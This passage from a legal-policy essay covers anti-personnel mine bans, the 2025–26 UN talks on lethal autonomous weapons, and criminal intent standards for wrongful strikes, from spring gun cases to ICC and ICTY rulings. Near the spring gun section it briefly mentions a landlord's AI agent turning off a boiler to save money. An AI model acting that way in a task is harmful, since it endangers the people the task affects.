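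The definition of an anti-personnel mine applies regardless of what the minelayer intended, whether there was a fence, or how long the mine stays active. Negotiators debated self-destructing mines at length, and Droege and Brehm have no doubt that the ban was meant to include them. The ICRC now proposes a similar ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

The definition excludes mines designed for vehicles, even if they have a device that explodes when someone tampers with the mine. But Tollefsen and Evans, two ICRC specialists in weapons and armed forces, note that some anti-vehicle mines have fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off. Someone who sets one off may suffer the same injury as from an anti-personnel mine. States have never agreed on whether the convention covers these mines.

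### The argument for banning the whole category

Governments can predict that farmers will lose legs to mines, even though a minelayer cannot know which farmers. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that Landmine Monitor counted at least 6,279 casualties in 2024, 90% of them civilians. In 2025 the count rose by about a tenth to 6,929, of whom 84% were civilians. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) puts the 2025 toll at at least 1,955 people killed and 4,930 injured, which leaves 44 casualties unaccounted for. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was the highest since 2020.

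Myanmar, where civil war continues, had 1,891 of the casualties, more than any other country for the third year running. About half of the civilian victims worldwide were children. The campaign, quoted by ABC News, says this is because children are more likely than adults to pick up explosives, often mistaking them for toys.

These figures include casualties from shells and bombs that failed to explode when fired, and from improvised mines, which have caused more casualties than any other type for several years. Factory-made anti-personnel mines accounted for only 833 recorded casualties in 2023, though this was the most since 2011. Armies also tend to conceal their own losses, so the true civilian share may be lower, but it would have to be far lower for civilian casualties to count as unexpected.

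Foreseeable harm alone would not justify a ban. Lorries foreseeably kill pedestrians, and governments respond by requiring brakes and licences and building crossings. Supporters of a mine ban therefore had to show that precautions do not work well enough for mines. Much of their evidence comes from a study that the ICRC commissioned in 1996, which reviewed 26 conflicts since the start of the Second World War and was endorsed by military officers from 19 countries. Droege and Brehm report that the study found that even professional armies had rarely marked and mapped minefields as law and their own doctrine required, and that doing so in battle was extremely difficult.

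In 1967, Australian soldiers laid an 11-kilometre barrier minefield in Phuoc Tuy province in southern Vietnam. The Viet Cong dug up many of the mines and planted them elsewhere. Tollefsen and Evans say that between May 1967 and November 1971, mines of the type used in the barrier killed 55 Australians and wounded or maimed about 250. They attribute around a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war to this minefield. The army knew exactly where it had laid the mines, but a map of those positions couldn't show where the Viet Cong had moved them.

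Violations of the general rules are also hard to prove. An accuser must show what a commander knew about a particular path and that the precautions the commander skipped were feasible. The soldiers who could testify may be dead or in another country, and the records may be missing too. The ICRC (2020) describes the ban on indiscriminate attacks as absolute, with no exception for what was feasible. But precautions such as recording are required only "as far as possible" (customary Rule 82), and an army can nearly always argue about what was possible.

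A ban removes the need to argue about whether a particular minefield is dangerous, much as a speed limit does for driving outside a school. A driver doing 50 in a 30 zone at four in the morning may endanger nobody, but the police can still fine him, because a rule that let each driver judge the danger would stop too few of the dangerous ones. Likewise, the convention forbids the minefield in the mountain pass as well as the one on the market path. Its supporters accept the loss of carefully managed minefields because they think armies gain little from them and seldom manage them carefully for long.

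### The case for keeping mines

Objections of this kind are older than the ban. When states adopted Article 51 in the 1970s, 77 voted for it, 16 abstained and only France voted against. France thought the definition of indiscriminate attacks was so complicated that it would hamper a country defending itself against an invader. France later joined the protocol without a reservation on this article, but the countries now leaving the mine ban have a similar worry.

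Finland, for instance, has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and a population of under six million, too few to station soldiers along the whole border. Anti-personnel mines can block a forest track, push attackers onto ground that artillery covers, and guard a depot while its garrison fights elsewhere. They also stop enemy engineers from removing anti-tank mines. A few hours' delay may be enough for reinforcements to arrive. Losing territory can be far worse for civilians than having a minefield nearby, a risk that advocates of the ban sometimes overlook.

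Such a country would also be mining its own soil, where its citizens will walk afterwards, so it has a strong reason to keep good maps. It could store the mines in peacetime, lay them only when an invasion seemed close, fence off the area and move the villagers out. If it did all this, few civilians might be hurt, and it would be unfair to compare it with a fleeing militia that mines a footpath.

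Self-deactivating mines strengthen the case. One way to measure the danger is in mine-days, counting one working mine in the ground for one day. If 10,000 ordinary mines all kept working for ten years, they would produce 36.5 million mine-days. The 10,000 in the valley, if they only just met the 1996 standard, would produce at most about 425,000:

- 300,000 in the first 30 days, if every mine lasted that long
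- 90,000 over the next 90 days, from 1,000 survivors
- about 35,000 over the rest of the ten years, from the last ten

That is a reduction of nearly 99%, and it is hard to dismiss if one cares mainly about the number of people hurt.

Critics reply that mines stored for years and then left in mud and snow may not work as the standard says they are designed to. Tollefsen and Evans cite an American government review of the 1991 Gulf War, which found much higher failure rates in the field than tests had predicted. They also cite technical studies of the PFM-1S, a self-destructing mine whose mechanism is unreliable and may leave the mine in a sensitive state. If 5% of the 10,000 mines kept working indefinitely, the valley would have 500 live mines instead of ten, and the last line of the calculation would grow fiftyfold, to about 1.8 million mine-days, which is still far below the figure for ordinary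 mines. The better objection may be that an army that believes its mines are safe will scatter more of them, and closer to houses.

The critics have the stronger evidence on guarded minefields. The 1996 study found that minefields work only when soldiers cover them with fire, and that attackers with clearing equipment can get through fairly quickly. So mines save fewer soldiers than the Finnish example suggests. Careful use of mines also depends on the defender keeping the ground. Once the line breaks, the defender can no longer maintain the fence or patrol it, and retreating troops may take the maps with them.

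The claim that mines are now useless is less convincing. Tollefsen and Evans argue that drones, sensors and precise artillery can replace them, and they find no significant evidence in Russian and Norwegian analyses that anti-personnel mines brought a measurable advantage in Ukraine. But they also say that reports on the war rarely separate anti-personnel from anti-vehicle mines, which would make such evidence hard to find. Both sides have kept laying mines, which suggests that they find them useful. The cost comparison is also weak. An American artillery shell filled with mines would cost about $13,500 at today's prices, against about $2,000 for a commercial surveillance system, but the shell holds 36 mines, and a surveillance system does not stop people from advancing.

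Drones can terrorise civilians too, as Tollefsen and Evans acknowledge. Their advantage for accountability is that somebody is usually flying them.

Some military officers in the countries concerned have not wanted mines back. Droege and Brehm cite the commanders of Latvia's armed forces in January 2024 and Estonia's in December 2024 to support the view that anti-personnel mines are of little use. Both governments decided to leave the convention within months of the Estonian statement.

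The remaining objection is that the major powers have not joined the ban. A ban that Russia ignores may restrain only the armies that would have used mines most carefully. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that mass use of mines since 2022 has given the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage". Droege and Brehm answer that the law of war does not depend on the enemy's good behaviour, and that a state protects its own civilians by following it. The point about civilians is plainly true of mines on the defender's own land, but it is harder to accept for a government that expects to lose that land without them.

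The convention has achieved more than the list of states outside it would suggest. Global Rift, citing Landmine Monitor, says that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. For years even the big states outside the treaty mostly avoided using mines, but Russia's war in Ukraine has shown that much of this restraint depended on peace.

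### Withdrawals, Ukraine and the United States

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. They cited the "security situation in our region". Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 members while the five were still withdrawing. The five have since left and Lebanon has joined, so the convention now has 162 members.

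All five left lawfully. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months are up, it remains bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to prevent governments from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to. Poland, at peace, could therefore leave in six months, while Ukraine, under invasion, cannot leave until the war ends.

Ukraine has instead told the United Nations that it is suspending the convention for the duration of the war. Landmine Monitor, Canada and the UN call this unlawful. No clause in the treaty permits suspension, and a right to suspend it in wartime would make the limit on withdrawal pointless. Landmine Monitor has also found that Ukraine is using anti-personnel mines. One can think Ukraine's reasons are far better than Russia's and still conclude that it is breaking a promise it made for exactly this situation. Mines and unexploded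 munitions may already contaminate about 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, more than a fifth of the country.

Some of the mines may be American, since the United States announced plans in November 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, although the convention forbids Ukraine to acquire them. The United States is bound by the 1996 protocol but not by the ban. Beyond the protocol and the general law of war, national policy determines what American forces may do with these mines, and successive presidents have loosened and tightened that policy without needing anyone else's consent.

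## Applying the mine rules to autonomous weapons

States wrote their mine protocols under the CCW, and they now use the same forum to discuss autonomous weapons. In 2023 its members asked a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) to draft the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Decisions required consensus, so any state could block wording it opposed.

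The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the draft as of 18 December 2025. The final report, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026, is weaker than that draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes this to states, including Russia and the United States, that insisted on changing provisions most other states supported.

Both versions cover weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. In a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair explained that this depends on what a system can do. The group had rejected proposals based on what designers built it to do. The drafters of the Mine Ban Convention had a similar concern when they dropped "primarily" from "primarily designed", but the new wording goes further because a maker cannot escape it by showing that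 the weapon was meant for something else. The chair also suggested a limit to the definition, which covers a weapon sent to find tanks that selects which ones to engage, but seems to exclude a weapon sent after a particular formation that an officer has chosen.

### Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit

The December text prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Suppose a colonel releases twenty munitions over a valley to hunt for artillery. She cannot anticipate the effects if she does not know what else in the valley might match the target profile. Even if she knows that combine harvesters might match it, she cannot limit the effects without a way to keep the munitions off them. The test does not require her to predict which harvester a munition would hit. It depends on the circumstances, so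 a similar weapon that hunts warships far out at sea might pass.

The adopted report does not contain this prohibition. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a meeting the following week, at which Brazil complained that the group had failed to recognise an existing legal duty. The ICRC said that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had found broad support but had been left out. The report kept more general restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. The mine protocols of 1980 and 1996 also left uncontrollable effects out of their definition of an indiscriminate attack, so this is the third time that states have omitted the idea from a CCW text.

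The omission does not make such attacks lawful. Article 51 still binds the states that have joined Additional Protocol I, and Panama pointed out at the same meeting that nobody can read the report as weakening existing bans. But anyone who accuses the colonel must now argue from general rules, as people who complained about minefields had to before 1997.

The report also doesn't mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Brazil said that every earlier version had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December text doesn't use those words, though the July 2026 draft does. Traceability probably matters most for deciding who should answer. If a munition hits a harvester, an investigator will want to know what its sensor registered and which stored pattern the reading matched. Without that record, it may be impossible to tell whether the colonel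 chose the wrong valley or a programmer wrote the wrong profile.

### Human judgement and control

According to the December text, the lawful use of autonomous weapons needs human judgement and control that suit the context. It lists five measures that states should take:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes, so that users can anticipate and control the effects
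- stop the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a human, including by learning as it runs
- make sure that someone can switch it off in time, or that it destroys or disables itself
- keep it inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

Much of this resembles the mine protocol of 1996. The perimeter serves some of the same purpose as a fence, and the self-destruct mechanism works like the timer in an artillery-delivered mine. But the protocol binds its members and limits how often a timer may fail, whereas the December text gives no figure. An army could fit a self-destruct mechanism that fails one time in five and still claim to have followed the list. It could also choose a timer instead of an off switch, though a six-hour timer would not protect a bus that drives into the area after ten minutes.

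The measure on mission parameters has no counterpart in the mine rules, because a mine cannot change its own trigger. It covers machines that learn after activation, which are the hardest case for holding the user responsible. Suppose the colonel's munitions learn that lorries often lead to guns, and begin striking lorries. She approved attacks on artillery and never considered lorries. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group three days before the report's adoption, urged states to keep the rule that only a human may change a weapon's targets. France and Norway said afterwards that the report contains no such limit. Norway said this was because some measures had not matured in time.

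The duty to review a weapon again after a significant modification is also gone. The United States said the group had just needed more time to agree on when and how to carry out such reviews. That is plausible because the question is technically difficult, but an army can update its weapons' software many times during the discussions.

The group kept a statement that control and human judgement are necessary, with a shorter set of measures. In the United Nations transcript, the American delegate calls the paragraphs on control "critical advances in our collective thinking", while the ICRC's delegate says the report restates general principles when the people building and using these weapons needed operational guidance. Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read those paragraphs as requiring constant, direct human control. Türkiye is probably right, because the definition describes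 weapons that act without an operator's intervention. But if nobody has to control the weapon during the attack, people must control it through limits they set beforehand, and the group removed several of those limits.

Human Rights Watch notes that the references to design and development have also disappeared. This affects who is accountable for a bad strike, because an officer can set only the limits that the software allows. If the developer provided no way to draw a boundary around a village, the officer must either use the weapon without one or not use it.

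### Responsibility that cannot pass to a machine

The third provision seems the most important for accountability. Under the December text, states, warring parties and individuals remain responsible "at all times" for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The adopted report keeps this principle, and the ICRC welcomed it.

The sentence appears to create no new duty. It makes people responsible "in accordance with applicable international law", so that law determines who is responsible and for what. The law of war already binds both states and people. Türkiye said before the adoption that the report's elements create no new legal obligations, and that even the paragraphs containing "must" only reflect duties that each state already has. Other states might dispute this reading of some paragraphs, but the report is not binding in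 any case.

Under the principle, a commander cannot excuse himself to an inquiry by saying that the machine chose the target. He remains responsible for his decisions, but he can still say that they were reasonable given what he knew. If everyone involved can truthfully say this, the principle gives no basis for blaming anyone, and the narrow version of the responsibility gap remains.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon. This seems right about the officer who has 20 seconds to approve a name. It is too strong as a general claim, because the soldier who mined the path to the well is to blame even though he no longer controls the mine.

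Suppose one of the colonel's munitions strikes a tractor and the farmer loses an arm. The December text requires states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations of the law of war, so the army that launched the munition investigates itself. The text doesn't require the army to tell the farmer what it found, or to do anything more if it concludes that the strike was a lawful mistake. The text also calls for training personnel and giving them understandable controls, which may protect other farmers, but it doesn't mention compensation or medical care. Under the Mine Ban Convention, by contrast, members that are able to help must provide assistance for survivors, whether or not anyone broke the law. At least on paper, then, a farmer injured by a mine has a stronger claim to help from governments than one injured by an autonomous munition.

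### The Red Cross proposal

In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to the July draft. One would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profiles otherwise represent people. The phrase "presence, proximity or contact" comes from the mine treaties. As in those treaties, it would keep a designer from escaping the ban by changing the sensor.

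The Mine Ban Convention covers mines "designed" for people to set off, which has left states arguing for years about anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses. The ICRC's version is broader on this point. It covers weapons "designed or used" in this way, so an army could not load a human target profile into a munition built to attack vehicles and claim that the ban didn't apply. The ICRC's ban would still permit a weapon that recognises a tank and kills the people inside, because the ban depends on what sets the weapon off.

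The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law. The risk concerns soldiers as well as civilians, because it is unlawful to attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and he may still be wearing the same uniform. An army that sends out weapons unable to recognise surrender may in effect be giving no quarter (leaving no survivors), which is a war crime. The ICRC also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may normally use force only when absolutely necessary, a rule that would be very hard to reconcile with a weapon that fires when it detects a person.

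The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how an army uses them or plans to use them, or because of where they are. In the ICRC's example, a civilian bus is a lawful target while it is carrying an army's troops. It stops being one when the army returns it to its ordinary route, but a weapon programmed to find that bus may strike it anyway. This risk is smaller with a tank, which is rarely put to civilian use.

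Earlier drafts included a restriction of this kind, and the ICRC objected that the July draft had dropped it. The December text uses only the term "military objects", which is vaguer than the phrase the ICRC wants, although the ICRC cites that paragraph as an earlier form of the rule. Under the restriction, an army would have to leave pickup trucks with mounted machine guns, the most dangerous vehicles in many civil wars, to weapons with a human operator. This drawback seems acceptable because local farmers also drive pickup trucks. The restriction would not remove all the danger to civilians, since children sometimes climb on abandoned tanks.

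The group adopted neither addition. The ICRC had already said that the July draft was a sufficient basis for treaty talks without them, and Human Rights Watch, which also wants to ban weapons that target people, was willing to leave the point to later negotiations. Both apparently thought starting negotiations was more urgent.

### Whether better sensors would answer the objection

The main argument against a ban is that autonomous weapons could become better than people at sparing civilians. Russia told the September meeting that such weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm. Heller makes a more careful version of this argument.

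The reply is good for objects that are military by nature, such as the tanks that Sauer's imagined mine would recognise. The ICRC's proposal would allow weapons aimed at such objects.

People are harder to classify, because whether a person is a lawful target often depends on what they are doing and why. A shepherd may carry a rifle to protect his sheep. A fighter may have put his rifle down to surrender, or to reload. A sharper camera shows the rifle more clearly but not the person's reasons. Software may eventually be able to judge this, however. A program might learn to recognise raised hands or a stretcher, and might do so more reliably at night than a frightened conscript. If a ban rests on the claim that machines cannot do this, its justification could be outdated within a few years.

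A better argument for a ban is that the number of civilians harmed depends on how often a weapon is used as well as how accurate it is. Suppose soldiers in a district decide whether to shoot 200 times in a month and wrongly shoot a civilian in 2% of cases, or four times. An army replaces them with munitions that err only 0.5% of the time. Because the munitions are cheap and risk no soldiers' lives, the army uses them 4,000 times. They hit 20 civilians, five times as many as the soldiers did, despite being four times as accurate. A limit on the number of strikes would help, and the December text included one, but a commander who is winning has little reason to set it low.

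Someone also has to check the claim that these weapons are accurate. Tests can show how a weapon handles situations the testers thought of, but an enemy will look for others, for example by dressing fighters as stretcher-bearers. States that rely on the promise of precision should therefore want rules on reliability and traceability, which would let others check that promise. Yet Russia was among the states whose demands weakened the September report, which no longer contains those rules.

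Defenders of autonomous weapons that target people still have one strong argument, which is that the case for banning them is largely a forecast. When states banned anti-personnel mines, they had evidence from decades of wars about how armies used them, and no comparable record exists for these weapons. If the forecast is wrong, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. But waiting for a record would mean letting the weapons injure people first, and it would be harder to persuade armies to give up weapons they had already bought. So far, the states that want these weapons have mostly asserted that they are safer, and on balance it seems right to ask those states to show it first.

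### What states want

Russia says existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that humans must keep control, but wants each state to decide how. The United States prefers voluntary norms. It told the United Nations meeting in September that the experts should spend more time, probably several years, clarifying how the present rules apply. It has also become warier of international rules on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against a UN resolution on the subject after supporting a similar one in 2024. Its delegation said the new resolution risked leading to global governance.

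Existing law covers a good deal. An officer who sends a weapon into a market without caring what it hits breaks the law whether or not the weapon uses AI. But if existing law is enough, governments should have little reason to object to writing down what it requires of these weapons. The ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit applied only "as required by" that law. Türkiye's statement suggests why a government might still object. Like the United States, Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it does not want its agreement to a text to count as evidence that the protocol's rules bind everyone.

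Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. According to the legal news service Jurist, the majority's view is that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria fears that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand thinks a treaty would set shared standards and improve compliance, and Ireland points out that armies are already using these weapons more and more. Campaigners share these reasons and also want a ban on weapons that target people.

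Singapore was sympathetic to a treaty but doubted that a premature one would help. It said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. The mine ban gives some support to both sides of this argument, since the big states outside it mostly avoided using mines until Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. By midweek campaigners had counted 98 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

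*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how little influence this majority had. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening delegates had put all its main parts in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference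 to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will bind them. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the new mandate a "significant step forward" and said that the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible. That is a fair defence of the ambassador, but Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The ICRC regretted the outcome. Stop Killer Robots said that delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using the technology.

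Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to make them outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine ban did in 1996. South Africa, which also wants a treaty, had warned in September against moving the talks, because the CCW brings together states with very different military interests. Outside the CCW, willing states could turn the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people into a treaty without needing Russia's agreement. The treaty would bind only the states that joined, and a civilian injured by anyone else's weapon would still have to rely on the older law.

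## Intent: what must be proved, and why it often cannot be

Under the older law, courts often start by asking whether anyone intended the harm. That is hard to answer when the victim sets off the device. English and American judges faced this problem before anyone had to consider it for autonomous weapons, in cases about the spring guns that landowners once used to guard gardens and farmhouses. A spring gun is a firearm rigged with a wire so that an intruder fires it. It works much like a tripwire mine.

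### Spring guns

Holbrook grew tulips in a walled garden near Bristol. After thieves took about £20 worth of flowers and roots, he set a spring gun there and put up no warning. One afternoon in March 1825, a neighbour's peahen flew into the garden. A servant was chasing it, and a nineteen-year-old called Bird offered to fetch it for her. He climbed the wall and caught his foot on the wire, and the gun shot him above the knee.

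In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), the Court of Common Pleas held Holbrook liable for injuring Bird with a spring gun, although he had no reason to have Bird in mind. Holbrook had refused to post a notice because he thought it would stop him from catching a thief. Chief Justice Best concluded that Holbrook meant to shoot somebody, since the gun could catch a thief only by shooting him. A notice might have changed the result, because in *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820) judges had rejected a claim by a man who walked into a wood knowing that it contained spring guns.

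In Iowa in 1967, Edward and Bertha Briney were tired of break-ins at an empty farmhouse they owned. They fixed a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed the gun at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at his wife's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who had come to take old bottles and jars, opened the door, and the shot tore away part of his shin bone. He pleaded guilty to a minor theft and was fined $50. He sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v Briney* (1971).

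Edward Briney testified that he had not intended to injure anyone. The one dissenting judge thought the jury should have decided whether the couple meant to shoot intruders or only to frighten them. That is a fair point about procedure, but the gun was aimed at an intruder's legs, which suggests that they meant to shoot.

For both courts, it was enough that the owners meant to hit whoever came in, even if they had no particular person in mind. The same reasoning applies to a soldier who mines a path, because he also wants the device to injure whoever sets it off. It does not apply to the landlord whose AI agent turned off the boiler, because he only wanted a smaller bill. Both spring gun cases were civil suits for money, and a prosecutor has to prove more.

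### Attacking civilians as a war crime

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes. Its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. Under Article 30, a person is guilty of any crime under the statute only if they acted with "intent and knowledge", unless the statute provides otherwise.

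Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who blows up a bridge to stop an enemy convoy, when he can see a family walking across it, therefore intends the family's deaths. If he merely thinks that somebody might be on the bridge, he does not intend that person's death.

Even the officer who sees the family may not be guilty of attacking civilians, because that crime requires civilians to be the object of the attack. In a 2008 ruling reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, an online legal library, ICC judges held that the crime first and foremost covers people who aim at civilians. They distinguished this from attacking only a military target while knowing that civilians will or may die too. The statute covers that situation with a separate crime, which requires the attacker to know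 that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

An honest mistake can defeat either charge, as with Heller's soldier and the stuffed animal. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) ask whether an operator who relied on faulty AI intelligence made a reasonable mistake of fact. But under Article 32 a mistake excuses a defendant if it means he lacked the required intent or knowledge, and the text does not require the mistake to be reasonable. An officer who bombs a wedding because his software labelled it a militia meeting may have a defence if he really believed the software.

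The statute has no special rule for mines. It makes it a crime to use inherently indiscriminate weapons, but only those that states have comprehensively banned and listed in an annex, which they have never adopted. So a soldier who buries a mine can break the Mine Ban Convention without committing a crime that the ICC can try.

### Sarajevo and Zagreb

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) used a wider test. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, and prosecutors accused him of a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's people from September 1992 to August 1994. The trial judges sentenced him to 20 years in prison, as the ICTY's *Judgement in the Case the Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* records. The appeal judges raised this to life in 2006.

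According to the ICTY's digest of the case, a person who recklessly attacks civilians attacks them "wilfully", though negligence is not enough. If the victims' status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person could have taken them for combatants. In a later case the judges explained that a person also acts with intent if he is unsure of the result but accepts it should it happen. Suppose a gunner fires at a figure in the dusk without caring whether it is a soldier or a civilian. A court could convict him under this test, but probably not under Article 30, because he doesn't know that he is shooting at a civilian.

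ICC judges once seemed ready to do the same. Badar (2009), in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, reports that they read the article in January 2007 as covering risks that a defendant accepts, but declined to rely on that reading in September 2008. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, treats it as settled that the court excludes recklessness.

Some lawyers think the wider test goes too far. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes the view that recklessness is enough for war crimes in general. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), about the American strike on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, warns that counting recklessness as intent could lead to prosecutions for lawful attacks. A pilot who lawfully bombs an ammunition depot, knowing that a nightwatchman will die, could face trial for intentionally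 attacking a civilian, and the court might never ask whether the harm was excessive.

That is a good reason not to treat every known risk as intent. But a court could apply recklessness only to mistakes about who or what the target is. It could then convict the gunner at dusk but not the pilot, who made no mistake about the depot. Most wrongful strikes by autonomous weapons would probably be mistakes about the target, so this narrower rule would still matter for them.

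Judges can also infer intent from the choice of weapon. In May 1995 Milan Martić, the leader of a breakaway Serb region in Croatia, had rockets fired at Zagreb over two days in response to a Croatian offensive, and he said publicly that he had given the order. The rockets killed seven people and wounded more than 200. Each rocket scattered 288 bomblets, and the crews fired from near maximum range, where a rocket could land about a kilometre from its aiming point. Martić's lawyers pointed out that there were military targets in the city. In 2007 the judges found that the weapon could not hit specific targets from that distance and that those involved knew what it would do in a crowded city, and they concluded that Martić had attacked civilians.

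This inference is strong when a weapon plainly cannot do what its user claims to have wanted. A man who says he was aiming at a ministry with a rocket too inaccurate to target a single building is either lying or did not care what he hit. The same inference would be much harder to draw about a commander whose autonomous weapon is right 199 times out of 200.

### When the machine picks the wrong target

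Marta Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) examines the crime of attacking civilians. An officer who relies on AI to find targets usually doesn't want to hit civilians, but he takes the risk that the system will hit some. Since the crime requires intent, a court might have to acquit him even if he knew about the risk. Bo therefore argues that the intent requirement should be read to cover a person who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians.

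She doubts that this would produce many convictions. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021), a summary of her article, most cases where people and machines work together would not meet even the lower standard, because autonomy changes the conditions in which people think and decide. Suppose a screen marks a van as a missile launcher, and the officer has seen the system get the last fifty vehicles right. To be reckless, he must be aware of a serious risk, and he may sincerely see none. People tend to trust automated systems too much, a habit known as automation bias. An officer who trusts the screen completely is harder to convict than one who has doubts, even though he may be more dangerous.

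In her 2025 reply to Heller, Bo found that nobody had yet been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI targeting systems. She expects future cases to concern what people failed to do, since their main job will be to supervise.

The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. Suppose the operator notices in time to stop it but chooses not to. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that a person can apparently commit a crime by doing nothing only if the crime requires a particular result, such as a death. Additional Protocol I defines unlawful attacks by the deaths or serious injuries they cause, but the Rome Statute defines them by the act of directing the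 attack. The ICC might therefore have to acquit an operator whom a court applying the protocol could convict. This is hard to defend, because the operator's choice was as deliberate as pulling a trigger.

### Knowing that someone will be hit

Suppose tests show that an autonomous weapon wrongly strikes a civilian once in every 200 engagements, and an army plans to use it 1,000 times. The army should expect five wrongful strikes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

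A general who approves the campaign knowing these figures can be almost certain that her weapons will wrongly hit someone. That seems close enough to the awareness Article 30 requires. But she does not know who the victim will be, and the chance of a wrongful hit in any single engagement is only 0.5%.

Not knowing the victim's name should not excuse a person who causes harm, any more than it excuses a minelayer. But people in charge of large projects often know that someone will be hurt. A minister who approves a thousand kilometres of motorway knows that people will die on it, and a hospital that performs 10,000 operations a year knows that some patients will die. Few people would say that the minister or the surgeons intended those deaths.

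Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* notes that American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, treats harm as intended if the person who caused it knew with substantial certainty that it would result. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, would limit this rule to harm to a particular person, or to someone in a small group within a limited area. Under that limit, a soldier who mines a village's only well intends the injury that follows, but the general probably does not intend the injuries her mines cause, because her possible victims are spread across a war zone.

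It is even harder to convict the general of attacking civilians, and she is probably not guilty however the attacks are counted. If each strike is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, she did not know that any particular strike would hit civilians. If the whole campaign is a single attack, she knew that it would hit about five civilians, but she aimed it at the enemy. A court is unlikely to find five deaths clearly excessive against 995 strikes on military targets.

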